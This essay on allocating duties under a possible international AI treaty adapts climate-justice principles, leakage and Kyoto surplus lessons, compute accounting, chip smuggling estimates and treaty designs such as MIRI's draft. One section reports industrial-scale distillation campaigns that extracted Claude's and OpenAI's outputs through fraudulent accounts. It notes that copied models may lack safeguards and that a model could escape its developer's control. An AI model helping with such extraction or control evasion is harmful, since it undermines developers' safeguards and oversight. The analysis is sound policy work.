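Caney defines the "beneficiary pays" principle to mean that someone who gains from a policy that harms third parties must stop pursuing it or help deal with the harm, even if others carried out the policy. Neumayer cites a study of 11 world regions in which past carbon dioxide emissions per person explained about two thirds of the differences in income per person in 1990.

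Caney's objection comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Without the Industrial Revolution, different people would have met and had different children, so nobody alive today would have existed. Industrialisation therefore can't have made anyone alive today better off than they would otherwise have been. One reply is that countries, unlike individuals, would have existed anyway and did become richer. Caney considers this reply but doubts it is fair to charge individuals for what their country gained before they were born.

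Parfit's non-identity problem hardly affects AI, because most of the people who profit from it were born before the first frontier model. A more practical problem is that the benefits are widely spread. A Kenyan hospital that runs a free Chinese model is a beneficiary, but few people would expect it to pay for that benefit. Shue answered a similar point about poor countries that gained from Western medicine and technology by arguing that they had mostly paid for what they received. That reply works for users who pay for a subscription, but not for those who, like the hospital, use a free model. Drafters could limit the principle to profits and tax revenue, which would cover the home states of developers and chip companies but not the hospital.

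Shue also defends payment according to ability, the principle that when several parties must contribute to a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. He imagines three people with yearly incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900, in a place where the poorest needs $750 to survive. Taking an equal share of one third from each would leave the poorest with $600, which is $150 less than they need.

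Critics say that higher rates for the rich discourage people from becoming productive. Shue answers that people need some incentive but not an unlimited one, and that more production is not always desirable. The second point is even stronger for AI, because a slightly weaker incentive to build dangerous models would be welcome. A bigger problem with any duty based on capacity is that ability to pay is unrelated to who creates the danger, so Switzerland would pay more per person than China regardless of how much danger each creates.

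Caney deals with this by combining the principles. He argues that those who have exceeded their quota since 1990 should compensate others. The most advantaged should cover the remaining emissions, which come from people who have died, people who were excusably ignorant and polluters who refuse to pay. They should also build institutions that discourage such refusal. Caney (2009) later argued that "polluter pays" needs revision, but still gave it an important role.

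The gap left by states that refuse to take part could be largest for AI, since the United States and China have so far stayed out of the main declarations. Other rich states could pay for research and inspectors in their place, but Norway's money can't remove a danger that arises in a Californian laboratory Norway has no power to inspect.

Shue found that his principles all led to the same practical conclusion about climate change, that rich industrial countries should bear the costs first. Their conclusions would differ more for AI. The United States would owe a lot as a contributor, as a beneficiary and as a rich country. China would owe a lot as a contributor but much less based on its income per person, and Switzerland would owe mainly because it is rich.

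### Responsibility for a shared structure

These principles are all ways to divide a burden. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), Iris Marion Young asked instead who should help change a system that keeps producing harm. Her example was clothing made in sweatshops. One American retailer, J.C. Penney, bought from over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries. A factory owner who paid starvation wages could blame competitors, the exporter could blame the retailer, and the retailer had often never dealt with the factory.

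Under what Young called the liability model, people are responsible for the harms they caused by voluntary and informed acts. She still applied this model to employers who broke the law, but thought it inadequate when thousands of people produced an unjust result by following accepted rules. Under her social connection model, everyone who takes part in producing such a result shares a responsibility to change the process behind it, whether or not they are to blame, and can do so only by acting with others.

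An AI race has some of the same structure. Each company can say it would slow down if its rivals did, and each government can say the same about other governments. Young also thought it pointless to demand compensation in proportion to contribution when nobody could trace who had caused what. If she is right, a treaty would only need to establish that a state takes part in the race, and could set the size of its duty some other way.

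Young admitted in 2005 that she had left open how else to assign responsibility, although she thought that power to influence the process was one important factor. Godoy (2013), in *Reconceiving Responsibility*, reports that her last book names four factors: power, privilege, interest in change and the ability to act collectively. He thinks the model begins to fail in practice, partly because it is unclear who decides what the injustice is and how to fix it. In the 1990s, a UN-backed ban on child labour left many children without income and forced them into more dangerous work. Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, defends Young against the charge of vagueness and uses her four factors as criteria for deciding when sanctions are appropriate. Applying these criteria still requires judgement, and none of them produces a percentage.

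*Why the Social Connection Model Fails* (Gunnemyr, 2020) makes the more basic objection that taking part is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of responsibility. AI provides plausible examples of both. A large country with no AI industry could pressure developers by closing its market, while a person who asks a chatbot for recipes takes part in the system but can do almost nothing about it.

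Young's approach has a diplomatic advantage. She observed that people who feel accused become defensive and look for someone else to blame. An American president might accept heavier duties more readily if the reason given is that the United States has the most power to reduce the danger, rather than that it owes a debt to the rest of the world.

### Whether a risk that came to nothing leaves a debt

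Climate philosophers argue about who should pay for the damage that past emissions have already caused by warming the planet. Most catastrophic AI risk concerns harm that has not happened. Suppose a developer ran a model in 2025 that had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. It caused none, and the developer deleted it at the end of the year. What does the developer's home state owe?

On one view, a state that created a risk but harmed no one owes nothing for it, because there is nobody to compensate. A driver who speeds through a village and hits no one does not owe the villagers damages. The International Court of Justice's rule on reparation is consistent with this view because it requires damage.

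The driver has still done something wrong, and the police can fine him. The villagers also bore a risk they had not agreed to, and people who agree to bear risks usually charge for it. An insurer keeps the premium even if the house does not burn down. By that reasoning, the state in the example owes the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would have caused. With a 1% probability and a $10 trillion loss, it owes $100 billion.

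The comparison with insurance is imperfect. An insurer earns its premium by promising to pay if a house burns down, but nobody has promised to pay for an AI catastrophe, and perhaps nobody could. There is also no agreed price for human extinction, and experts' estimates of the probability differ by a factor of ten or more. Such a charge makes more sense when a government sets it in advance, because the developer can then avoid it by not taking the risk.

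Butt touches on the same problem when he asks what past emitters needed to know. He requires only that they understood they were posing a threat, even if they were unsure it would materialise. Knowingly posing a threat is enough to show fault, but it does not in itself create damage to repair. A risk that passed without causing harm can therefore justify fining a state that has shown itself careless, or inspecting it more closely, but it is a weak basis for a debt proportional to its share of harm.

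Some past acts still create risk today. If the developer had published its model instead of deleting it, people could still misuse the copies. Holding the developer's home state responsible for that present risk would not require a theory of responsibility for past risks.

### What accumulates

Neumayer's formula leaves out emissions that have already left the atmosphere. An AI treaty could likewise count only past activity that still adds to the danger. Newer chips make old ones obsolete before they wear out. Developers replace closed models within a year or two and can switch the old ones off, but published methods and released weights persist.

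A simple formula for a state's historical score is

H = Σ aₜ · d^(T−t)

Here aₜ is the state's activity in year t, T is the present year, and d is the share of any activity that still counts a year later. If d is 1, H is a running total, like cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. If d is 0, H includes only the present year's activity.

Suppose state A has 10 units of activity in each year from 2022 to 2026, and state B has 40 units in 2026 and none before. If d is 0.5, A's score is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625, or about 19.4.

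| Share that still counts a year later (d) | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 40 |
| 0 | 10 | 40 |

State A ranks first only if d is above about 0.89, meaning activity takes more than about six years to lose half its weight. If d is 0.5, A's score can never exceed 20, however long A continues at 10 units a year, because at 20 the score would lose as much each year as it gains.

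Each kind of activity needs its own value of d. For example, a drafter might choose 0.3 for closed models and 0.9 for open-weight ones. After three years, 10 units of closed models would count as 0.27 and 10 units of open-weight models as 7.3. Even 0.9 might be too high for an open-weight model if defenders soon fix the weaknesses it can exploit. A published method may become more dangerous as cheaper chips let more people use it, and no value of d between 0 and 1 can represent that increase.

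Scientists can measure how quickly greenhouse gases disappear, but negotiators would have to choose d for AI, and states with a long record would want a low value. Neumayer noticed a related incentive with climate debts. Because these debts shrink as the gases decay, debtor countries would want to pay slowly and late, while creditors would want early payment.

The choice of d would matter little for a state whose activity was growing fivefold a year. Its score would be 1.25 times its latest year's activity if d were 1, and 1.11 times if d were 0.5. The choice would matter much more for states whose growth has slowed, or that have published many open-weight models.

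### Duties based on what states can still change

A treaty could assign duties according to future risk rather than past conduct. Planned compute is the most direct basis. A state whose companies intend to build half of next year's new capacity would pay half the cost of inspecting it. States would pay before the risk arose, but their shares would depend on announced plans, which led to errors in TRG's ranking.

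Present capacity to reduce risk differs from ability to pay. The Netherlands has a modest share of the world's income, but it can decide who gets the most advanced chipmaking machines. According to a review of Young's last book, *Responsibility for Justice*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, what others can ask of people or institutions depends partly on their power over the problem. Assigning duties by capacity would give the heaviest ones to the United States and China, and substantial ones to chip suppliers that may have done nothing wrong.

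Duties could also be assigned to the state that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should usually put the cost on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. Suppose a developer's home state could prevent a theft of model parameters by spending $1 billion on security, while the rest of the world would have to spend $50 billion on defences against the stolen model. The home state should clearly act, but it shouldn't necessarily pay the whole bill, particularly if it is poor. The Kyoto Protocol's clean development mechanism separated the question of who acts from the question of who pays by letting rich countries pay for cheaper emission cuts in poor ones.

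| Basis | States with the heaviest duties | States with the lightest duties |
|---|---|---|
| Past contribution | Early developers of frontier models | Late entrants |
| Benefit | Home states of profitable developers and chip companies | States that mostly buy AI |
| Ability to pay | Rich states, with or without an AI industry | Poor states, including careless ones |
| Planned compute | Fast-growing developers and host states | States whose growth has slowed |
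| Capacity to reduce risk | Home states of leading developers, chip suppliers | States with no influence over developers |
| Lowest cost of prevention | States with cheap safeguards they have not yet adopted | States that have already taken the cheap precautions |

Late entrants have a reason to prefer historical measures. A Gulf state that opens its first large data centre in 2027 would rank low on a historical measure but could rank near the top on planned compute. An incumbent such as the United States would rank high on both, though it would probably prefer a measure that also gave its new competitors substantial duties. A late entrant's advantage may not last long, because if it grows as quickly as state B, it will soon rank high on a historical measure too.

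If a treaty capped compute, incumbents could ask for permits in proportion to what they already used, an approach climate negotiators call grandfathering. Past activity would then earn a state a larger allowance instead of a heavier duty. Neumayer cites estimates that a 16.5% cut in global emissions by 2020 would have cost the industrialised countries $119 billion with grandfathered permits and $914 billion with equal permits per person.

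### How much the choice of principle matters

Climate researchers have tested how far these choices change what each country owes. In *A principle-based framework to determine countries' fair warming contributions* (2025), Li, Pelz and colleagues first gave each of 195 countries a share of the warming that the Paris Agreement allows, in proportion to its expected population in 2050. In three of their four versions, they then raised or lowered that share by up to half, according to the government's borrowing costs, national income per person, or past sales of fossil fuels. Finally, they subtracted the warming each country had already caused.

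In every version, between 84 and 90 countries had used up their share for 1.5°C of warming by 2021. In the version without adjustments, India still had 77% of its share left. Other countries' results depended more on how the researchers measured each principle. When they measured ability to pay by borrowing costs instead of income, China, India and Indonesia got smaller allowances, and Russia, Iran and Brazil got larger ones. Using past fossil fuel sales as the measure of benefit reduced the allowances of Norway, Britain and the Gulf states.

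Of the choices Li and colleagues examined, the starting year mattered most, followed by the combination of principles and the indicators that represented them. A late industrialiser can lose its advantage quickly. South Korea, for example, had 52% of its share left in 1990 and none by 2006.

The stable total of 84 to 90 countries offers only limited reassurance, because all four versions start from equal shares per person and subtract past emissions. None of them tests ability to pay by itself or a purely forward-looking rule. *Calculating countries' fair shares for addressing climate change* (Ives, 2025) covers a wider range with an interactive tool that applies "polluter pays", "beneficiary pays", ability to pay, grandfathering and equality over time. The tool is meant to let negotiators test their own ideas of fairness rather than to produce a single correct answer. Ives also separates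 how costs are shared from how rights to emit are shared. Drafters of an AI treaty would need the same separation, because a state that agreed to pay 40% of the cost of inspections might otherwise claim 40% of the permitted compute.

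## How a state's score could fall without its risk falling

Governments and companies can game a measure by moving the counted activity elsewhere or by changing only how it appears in the accounts. Climate policymakers have dealt with both problems for decades.

### Carbon leakage and Kyoto's surplus allowances

Economists express leakage as a rate:

leakage rate = rise in emissions outside the regime ÷ cut in emissions inside it

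If a treaty's members cut emissions by 100 tonnes and other countries emit 20 tonnes more as a result, the carbon leakage rate is 20%. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes two main causes. Higher energy prices can lead factories to move to countries with laxer rules. And when members burn less fuel, the world price of fuel falls, so other countries burn more.

Two of the Kyoto models the IPCC reviewed estimated leakage at 5 to 15% and 6 to 17%. A third estimated 25 to 130%, partly because it modelled steel or cement from different countries as interchangeable. A rate above 100% would mean the treaty increased global emissions. The IPCC thought such results unlikely, because the industries that could move produced only 15 to 20% of industrialised countries' emissions and governments usually gave them exemptions.

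Studies of the EU's emissions trading scheme have mostly found no direct leakage. But the EU gave heavy industry many free allowances, so these studies can't show whether leakage would have occurred without them. Research on Kyoto's targets did find signs of leakage. In countries with targets, imports rose by about 5% and became about 8% more carbon-intensive.

AI could leak more than steel does. Transport costs and local market conditions help keep factories at home, according to the IPCC, but a developer can send a finished model across a border in hours. A new data centre takes years to build, though a developer can often rent an existing one. Leakage would also have to be measured in risk:

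risk leakage = leakage rate × (risk per unit outside ÷ risk per unit inside)

If 40% of the compute cut under a treaty reappears outside it, where each unit carries three times the risk, the risk leakage is 120% and the treaty has increased global risk.

Kyoto also produced reductions that existed only on paper. It set most states' allowances relative to their 1990 emissions, but by 1997 the collapse of Soviet industry had cut emissions in Russia and Ukraine far below that level. Both states received allowances that they didn't need and could sell. According to *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* (Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor, 2001), four Eastern European states instead chose base years in which their emissions had been 15 to 17% higher than in 1990. The paper also predicted the surplus, and valued the Russian and Ukrainian part at $22 billion to $170 billion in its central scenario.

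*Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained* (Kollmuss, 2013) puts the surplus from all states at more than 13 billion tonnes by the end of the first period, in 2012. Russia held 5.8 billion and Ukraine 2.6 billion. For the second period, Ukraine offered to keep its emissions 24% below the 1990 level, a limit 81% above its average emissions in 2008 to 2010.

Governments meeting in Doha in 2012 agreed to cancel any new allowances above a state's average emissions in those three years. Kollmuss estimated that this would turn a surplus of 2.7 billion allowances in the second period into a shortage of 2.2 billion. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan threatened to withdraw. The Doha amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the second period.

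An AI treaty could repeat Kyoto's mistake if it measured cuts in compute from a fixed base year. Technical progress could create a surplus in AI, as economic collapse did under Kyoto. A developer that learned to reach the same capability with 90% less compute would record a 90% cut with no fall in risk. Announced plans would make an even worse baseline. If the treaty had accepted TRG's figures for 2025, the United Arab Emirates could have cancelled one unbuilt campus and claimed a cut of 20 million H100-equivalents.

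### What each AI measure would miss

| What the treaty counts | How the score could fall | Why the risk would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Compute on a state's territory | Developers train abroad or rent computing there | They can bring the finished model home |
| Compute that a state's firms own | A firm moves chips to an affiliate whose owners are hard to trace | The same people use the chips |
| Training runs above a threshold | Developers split a run or keep it just below the line | The model is almost as capable |
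| Models released | A company puts several models under one name, or keeps one for internal use | The models still exist |
| Chip exports to uninspected buyers | An intermediary buys the chips and re-exports them | The same buyer gets them |

Thresholds create the strongest incentive to lower a score without reducing risk. If a treaty counts all the compute in any run of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, a developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP can remove the run's entire contribution to the score by using a fifth less compute. If the treaty counted only the compute above the threshold, the same change would lower the score by 0.2 × 10²⁶, close to the actual cut in compute, instead of 1.2 × 10²⁶. Developers could still lower the score by splitting a run into smaller ones, unless the treaty also added together all the compute that went into each model.

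Tax economists look for avoidance by checking whether suspiciously many people report incomes just below a threshold. A treaty body could check for a similar cluster of training runs, but there are only a few dozen large runs a year, and better training methods can bring a run below the threshold as easily as avoidance can.

A score that counted model releases would reward secrecy. A company that kept its best model for its own research would lose sales, but its research might speed up, and its home state's score would not rise. Outsiders also could not test the model. This is a poor incentive if loss of control is the main worry, because a model can escape its developer's control before anyone else has used it.

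### Training in another country's data centres

Chinese developers already do some of their computing in Southeast Asia. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build models on Nvidia servers and take the models back to China. The Malaysian government said it was checking the report (Fortune, 2025). More recently, the *New York Times* reported that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips in the Malaysian state of Johor on behalf of Alibaba (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

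Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that some projects depend on demand from Chinese companies. Thailand approved a $24.8 billion project for ByteDance's TikTok. Avoiding the American chip ban is only one motive. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) also mentions strong local demand from online shopping, so a treaty body couldn't treat every Chinese-owned server in Bangkok as relocated training.

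Most of this was not smuggling. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips outside China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent commercially. Renting just over 7% of those would give Chinese customers as much compute as all the chips smuggled into China, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

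### How researchers estimate smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reaches its median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total compute, by estimating this quantity from both ends of the trade.

At the export end, the researchers counted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents of chips reported missing or diverted in indictments and news stories. Two cases account for most of these, and courts have not yet tested many of the allegations. The researchers discounted the total for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that outsiders detect about 25% of smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%. Before any discount, 300,000 detected chips would imply a true total of 375,000 at the highest detection rate and 3 million at the lowest.

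The resale method multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the chips each one sells. It gave a median of 700,000, while the export method gave 530,000. Averaging simulated results from the two methods produced a final range narrower than either method's own. The narrower range is justified only if the methods' errors are largely independent, but both methods rely partly on the same news reports.

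Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips in three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. It called the data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents.

C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, used documents that name the chips to trace 50 shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Those shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, but prosecutors in a single American case allege that $2.5 billion of hardware was diverted. A treaty body that counted only shipments it could document would miss nearly all of the trade.

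C4ADS also looked at Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Counting chips by owner would require assigning Megaspeed's to some state, but a government would not accept a higher score because a company's owners may have ties to its country.

### Copying a capability through a model's outputs

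A developer can also reduce the compute it needs by distilling someone else's model, which means training a weaker model on the stronger model's outputs. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. By distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use, a developer can gain capabilities that the competitor paid to develop.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic had named seven Chinese laboratories and linked Alibaba to a campaign of 151 million exchanges. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published the same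 month, describes an attempt, begun in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI go further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six companies, call copying the core of those companies' development strategy, and conclude that it shortens development and lowers the cost of training a frontier model. These accounts come from the Chinese companies' American competitors and from a rival government, and none includes a figure for how much compute the copying saved.

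By a rough calculation, copying probably can't replace most of the training. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would provide 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 15 trillion in the earlier training example. Even the Alibaba campaign would provide only about 1% of that total. The copier probably still has to teach its model to predict text in the usual way, and saves mainly on the later training and experiments that make a model good at difficult tasks.

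Training a model on another model's outputs could still distort national scores. Suppose a developer in state A uses 100 units of compute to build a model, and a developer in state B builds an equally capable one with 60 units and many outputs copied from A's model. A compute count gives state A 62.5% of the total and state B 37.5%. If the treaty also counts inference, state A's score rises slightly further, because its data centres generated the copied outputs. Anthropic says copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so state B's model might be the more dangerous of the two.

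Drafters could address this better by testing finished models, because a capability test gives the same result however the developer acquired the capability. A fixed correction for copying wouldn't solve the problem, because it could quickly go out of date. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data copiers obtain by 90 to 99%, so a correction based on figures from the summer would have been out of date by October.

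### Who would misreport, and in which direction

A state that expects duties in proportion to its score has a reason to understate that score. It may also want to keep its military computing secret, or it may not collect the data. When Victor and his co-authors wrote in 2001, Ukraine had reported no official emissions estimates, although it stood to receive billions of dollars' worth of allowances.

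The incentive reverses in a base year. A government wants a high first figure and low later ones if later duties depend on cuts from a starting level, or if states receive permits in proportion to what they already use.

Some governments would want a high score every year. A high AI ranking attracts investors and pleases ministers. It might also bring votes, since Trager and colleagues suggested reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries. At the International Monetary Fund, a member's quota similarly determines both how much money it must pay in and most of its voting power, and emerging economies have spent years asking for larger quotas. If an AI treaty tied votes and costs to the same score, a government's wish for more votes would partly offset its wish for lower costs, but the two would rarely balance. A Gulf state might gladly pay more for a seat, while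 the United States would expect a seat whatever its score.

Companies have mixed motives too. A cloud provider may want its data centres to look large to investors but small to a regulator. Securities law punishes false statements to investors, so a treaty body should compare what companies tell it with what they tell investors.

### Countermeasures and what they cost

One countermeasure is to count compute by both location and control, and give each state the higher of its two totals. Suppose a Chinese company has 100 units at home and moves 30 to Malaysia. A territorial count would lower China's score to 70. Under the combined rule, China's score stays at 100 and Malaysia gets 30. The scores now add up to 130, so the treaty body would have to rescale them before using them to divide a budget.

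American export controls already depend on both where chips are going and where the recipient's ultimate parent is headquartered. In guidance from May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another embargoed country, even where it was not enforcing its destination rules. The November rule added data centres that provide significant compute to such companies.

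Host states bear much of the burden of stricter rules. Bankers said about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped even before the November rule (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). After the rule took effect, Nvidia told its partners it would temporarily suspend server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, an industry insider told Yicai Global. A treaty that counted foreign users would probably need to give host states time and money to set up checks on customers.

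Comparing two countries' customs records provides a check that doesn't depend on one government's honesty. Epoch AI used this method to find the gap between China's recorded server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia's recorded exports. It probably worked because selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so importers there had little reason to hide them. If every imported chip raised China's score, they would have a reason, and the check could stop working. False labels also make customs records less reliable. Malaysian customs officers intercepted 72 AI servers worth $13 million that exporters had declared as computer components, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026).

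Electricity use is harder to disguise at a single site. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents works out at 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate 10,000 would draw about 11 megawatts, so an operator that declares 10,000 but draws 100 megawatts would have to explain the difference. National figures are much less useful, because all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would use about 6.5 terawatt-hours a year, less than 0.1% of China's electricity. Christoph notes that cloud companies already track use by the chip-hour. Their records would be more precise than electricity data, but inspectors would need access to them.

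Drafters could also use several indicators together. Training abroad and copying existing models both lower a state's territorial compute, but neither lowers its developers' capability scores. If five indicators have equal weight and a state scores equally on all of them, gaming one down to zero cuts its total score by a fifth. Using several indicators would require more negotiation over weights and more data collection. A simpler option is to keep one main indicator and use the others to decide whom to audit, such as a state whose compute had halved while its models kept improving.

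Any measure will also need regular revision. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its total for the world's AI chips by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). That is about as much compute as Chinese companies openly own. Two weeks later it added estimates of smuggled chips. Researchers can publish such corrections overnight, but a treaty body's corrections would change what governments owe. The Doha amendment is a warning against leaving revision to a vote of the states that benefit from the error. A treaty could instead let a technical panel revise the figures on fixed dates and adjust each state's next bill by the difference.

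None of these checks applies to a state that stays outside the treaty. The EU handles a similar problem in climate policy with a border charge, which from 2026 makes importers of steel, cement and some other goods pay roughly what European producers pay for carbon. Members of an AI treaty could likewise charge for AI services from non-parties, or ban AI imports from them and chip sales to them, as Trager and colleagues proposed. But a border charge can't stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model, and either measure would cost members a great deal if the United States stayed out.

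Buyers who are refused chips could also turn to suppliers outside the treaty. A data-centre expert told Yicai Global that Southeast Asian operators may respond to the American rules by finding customers outside China or adopting Chinese chips, which still need time to mature. If they adopt Chinese chips, American export records will no longer show how much compute they have.

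## Turning a measure into treaty duties

A score has no effect until drafters attach duties to it. In existing treaties, governments have done this in four ways: by a continuous formula, a threshold, a negotiated list, or letting each state choose for itself.

### Four ways to convert a score

The United Nations uses a formula to divide its regular budget. Officials start from each member's share of world income, averaged over periods of three and six years, and reduce the shares of poorer countries with large foreign debts. Countries whose income per person is below the world average also get a discount:

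discount = 80% × (1 − country's income per person ÷ world average)

If a country has 1% of the world's income and half the average income per person, its discount is 40% and its share falls to 0.6%. Members with above-average income per person make up the difference. Every member pays at least 0.001%, the least developed countries pay no more than 0.01%, and no member pays more than 22%, a ceiling that only the United States reaches.

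The formula needs only figures for income, population, debt and exchange rates, which most governments already collect. It also adapts well to change. The General Assembly adopts a new scale every three years, and China's share rose from about 1% in 2000 to 20% in 2025 without anyone having to agree that China had moved to a new category. A country's share still jumps at one point, when its income passes the world average, because it loses its discount and starts paying for other countries' discounts.

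The UN's 22% ceiling would work badly for a score as concentrated as AI compute. On Epoch AI's customs-based figures, the United States has 72% of the chips and China about 10%. If a treaty charged states in proportion to their chips but kept the ceiling, the other states would have to cover the remaining 50 percentage points of the US share. China would then reach the ceiling too, and would pay as much as the United States despite having a seventh as many chips. Every other state would pay about three times its share of the chips.

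The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out gases that destroy the ozone layer, let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kg of the main gases per person each year. For a country of 50 million people, that threshold was 15,000 tonnes a year. Officials calculated consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and weighted each gas by its power to destroy ozone, so a tonne of the most harmful gas counted ten times as much as a tonne of an ordinary refrigerant. Scientists could work out these risk weights from chemistry.

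A threshold needs accurate data only for states close to it. But under the Montreal Protocol, a developing country just over the limit on consumption per person got no extra time to comply. Countries can also keep a status long after their circumstances change. The protocol did not define "developing country", so its parties drew up a list, and South Korea and the United Arab Emirates are still on it. A limit per person would also make little sense for AI, because it would allow China four times as many chips as the United States.

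The Kyoto negotiators listed states and their emissions targets in an annex. The European Union had to cut its emissions by 8%, the United States by 7% and Japan by 6%, while Russia could stay at its 1990 level and Iceland could emit 10% more. Governments need very little data to negotiate such a list, although they need emissions records to check compliance. The list is also very hard to change, because adding a state requires an amendment and that state's written consent. In 2006 the parties agreed to add Belarus, which wanted to be listed, but too few ratified the amendment. South Korea was never listed, although it had joined the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, a year before the Kyoto conference.

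Under the Paris Agreement, each state writes its own plan every five years and should make each plan more ambitious than the last. The state needs data mainly to track its own progress, and it can take on more as it grows richer without being reclassified. Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* recommends this model for AI because it is more flexible than a classic treaty. That flexibility would suit pledges of money or technical help, where even a small contribution helps. It would work much less well for limits on training, because a government that fears a rival will want to know the rival's limit before choosing its own. States can also leave the Paris Agreement, as the United States has done twice.

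### Matching each duty to a measure

The Montreal Protocol uses more than one measure. Its threshold determines which countries may delay their cuts, while the UN scale of assessments determines how much each richer party pays into a fund that helps developing countries adopt safer chemicals. An AI treaty would have at least five kinds of duty, and no single measure suits all of them.

Limits on training should be based on a state's current frontier activity. If a state's companies trained large models until 2025 and then stopped, a score based on past activity would require the state to cut training that had already ended. Limits based on chip stocks would fall on states that use their chips mostly for other work, such as ranking videos, and limits based on wealth would fall on states such as Switzerland, which has no frontier AI industry.

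Drafters would still have to choose between proportional cuts and a common ceiling. If the leading state trains with 100 units of compute and its rival with 40, halving both leaves them with 50 and 20, so the leader keeps its advantage. A common ceiling of 40 makes them equal, but the leader gives up 60 units and the rival none. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. If he is right, Beijing would reject proportional cuts, and Washington would be hard to persuade to accept a common ceiling.

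A treaty should allocate inspections according to the compute stock located in each state, because inspectors have to visit the chips. The count should include chips that only recommend videos, since outsiders need a visit to learn what the chips are doing. The number of chips matters more here than a state's share of the world total. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If an inspectorate sent 72% of its staff to the United States and hardly anyone to small states, those small states would be an obvious place to hide a data centre.

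A state's duty to license exports should depend on how much control it has over supply. The duty should be heaviest where buyers have no substitute, as with Dutch lithography machines, and lighter where they have a choice of suppliers. The Dutch duty should therefore shrink if China builds machines of its own. A compute score is the wrong measure for this duty because it would give the Netherlands almost no duties. Export volume isn't the right measure either, because a licence has little effect if the buyer can go elsewhere.

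Funding is different, because a dollar from Norway pays for as much inspection as a dollar from California. The treaty body needs money from states that can afford it, or from those that profit from AI, and the UN scale of assessments already measures ability to pay. Billing states by their contribution to risk would give them a reason to reduce it, but probably a weak one, because a share of an inspectorate's budget would be tiny next to what companies spend on data centres.

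Compensation for a disaster has to be based on who caused it. Investigators would try to find out which model was involved, who released it and which government had failed to supervise the developer. They could not learn any of this from the previous year's score. If a state with 2% of the world's compute let a developer release the model that caused the damage, it would be wrong to charge that state only 2% of the cost.

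However, governments can collect money for compensation before anyone is at fault. The international fund for oil spills takes contributions from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year, in proportion to the tonnage. The companies pay for spills from other people's ships. An AI fund could charge developers for compute in the same way, though it would cover limited accidents better than a global catastrophe.

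### How published treaty designs assign duties

The most detailed published design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft would put the same limits on every party, and most of its duties attach to activities or facilities:

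| Duty in MIRI's draft | What it attaches to |
|---|---|
| Ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of existing models above 10²³ | Activity |
| Report runs above 10²² FLOP in advance and let inspectors monitor them | Activity |
| Restrict research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or weakens verification | Activity |
| Move any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility | Facility |
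| Monitor chip factories or shut them down | Facility |
| Pay the regular budget | Members of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China |

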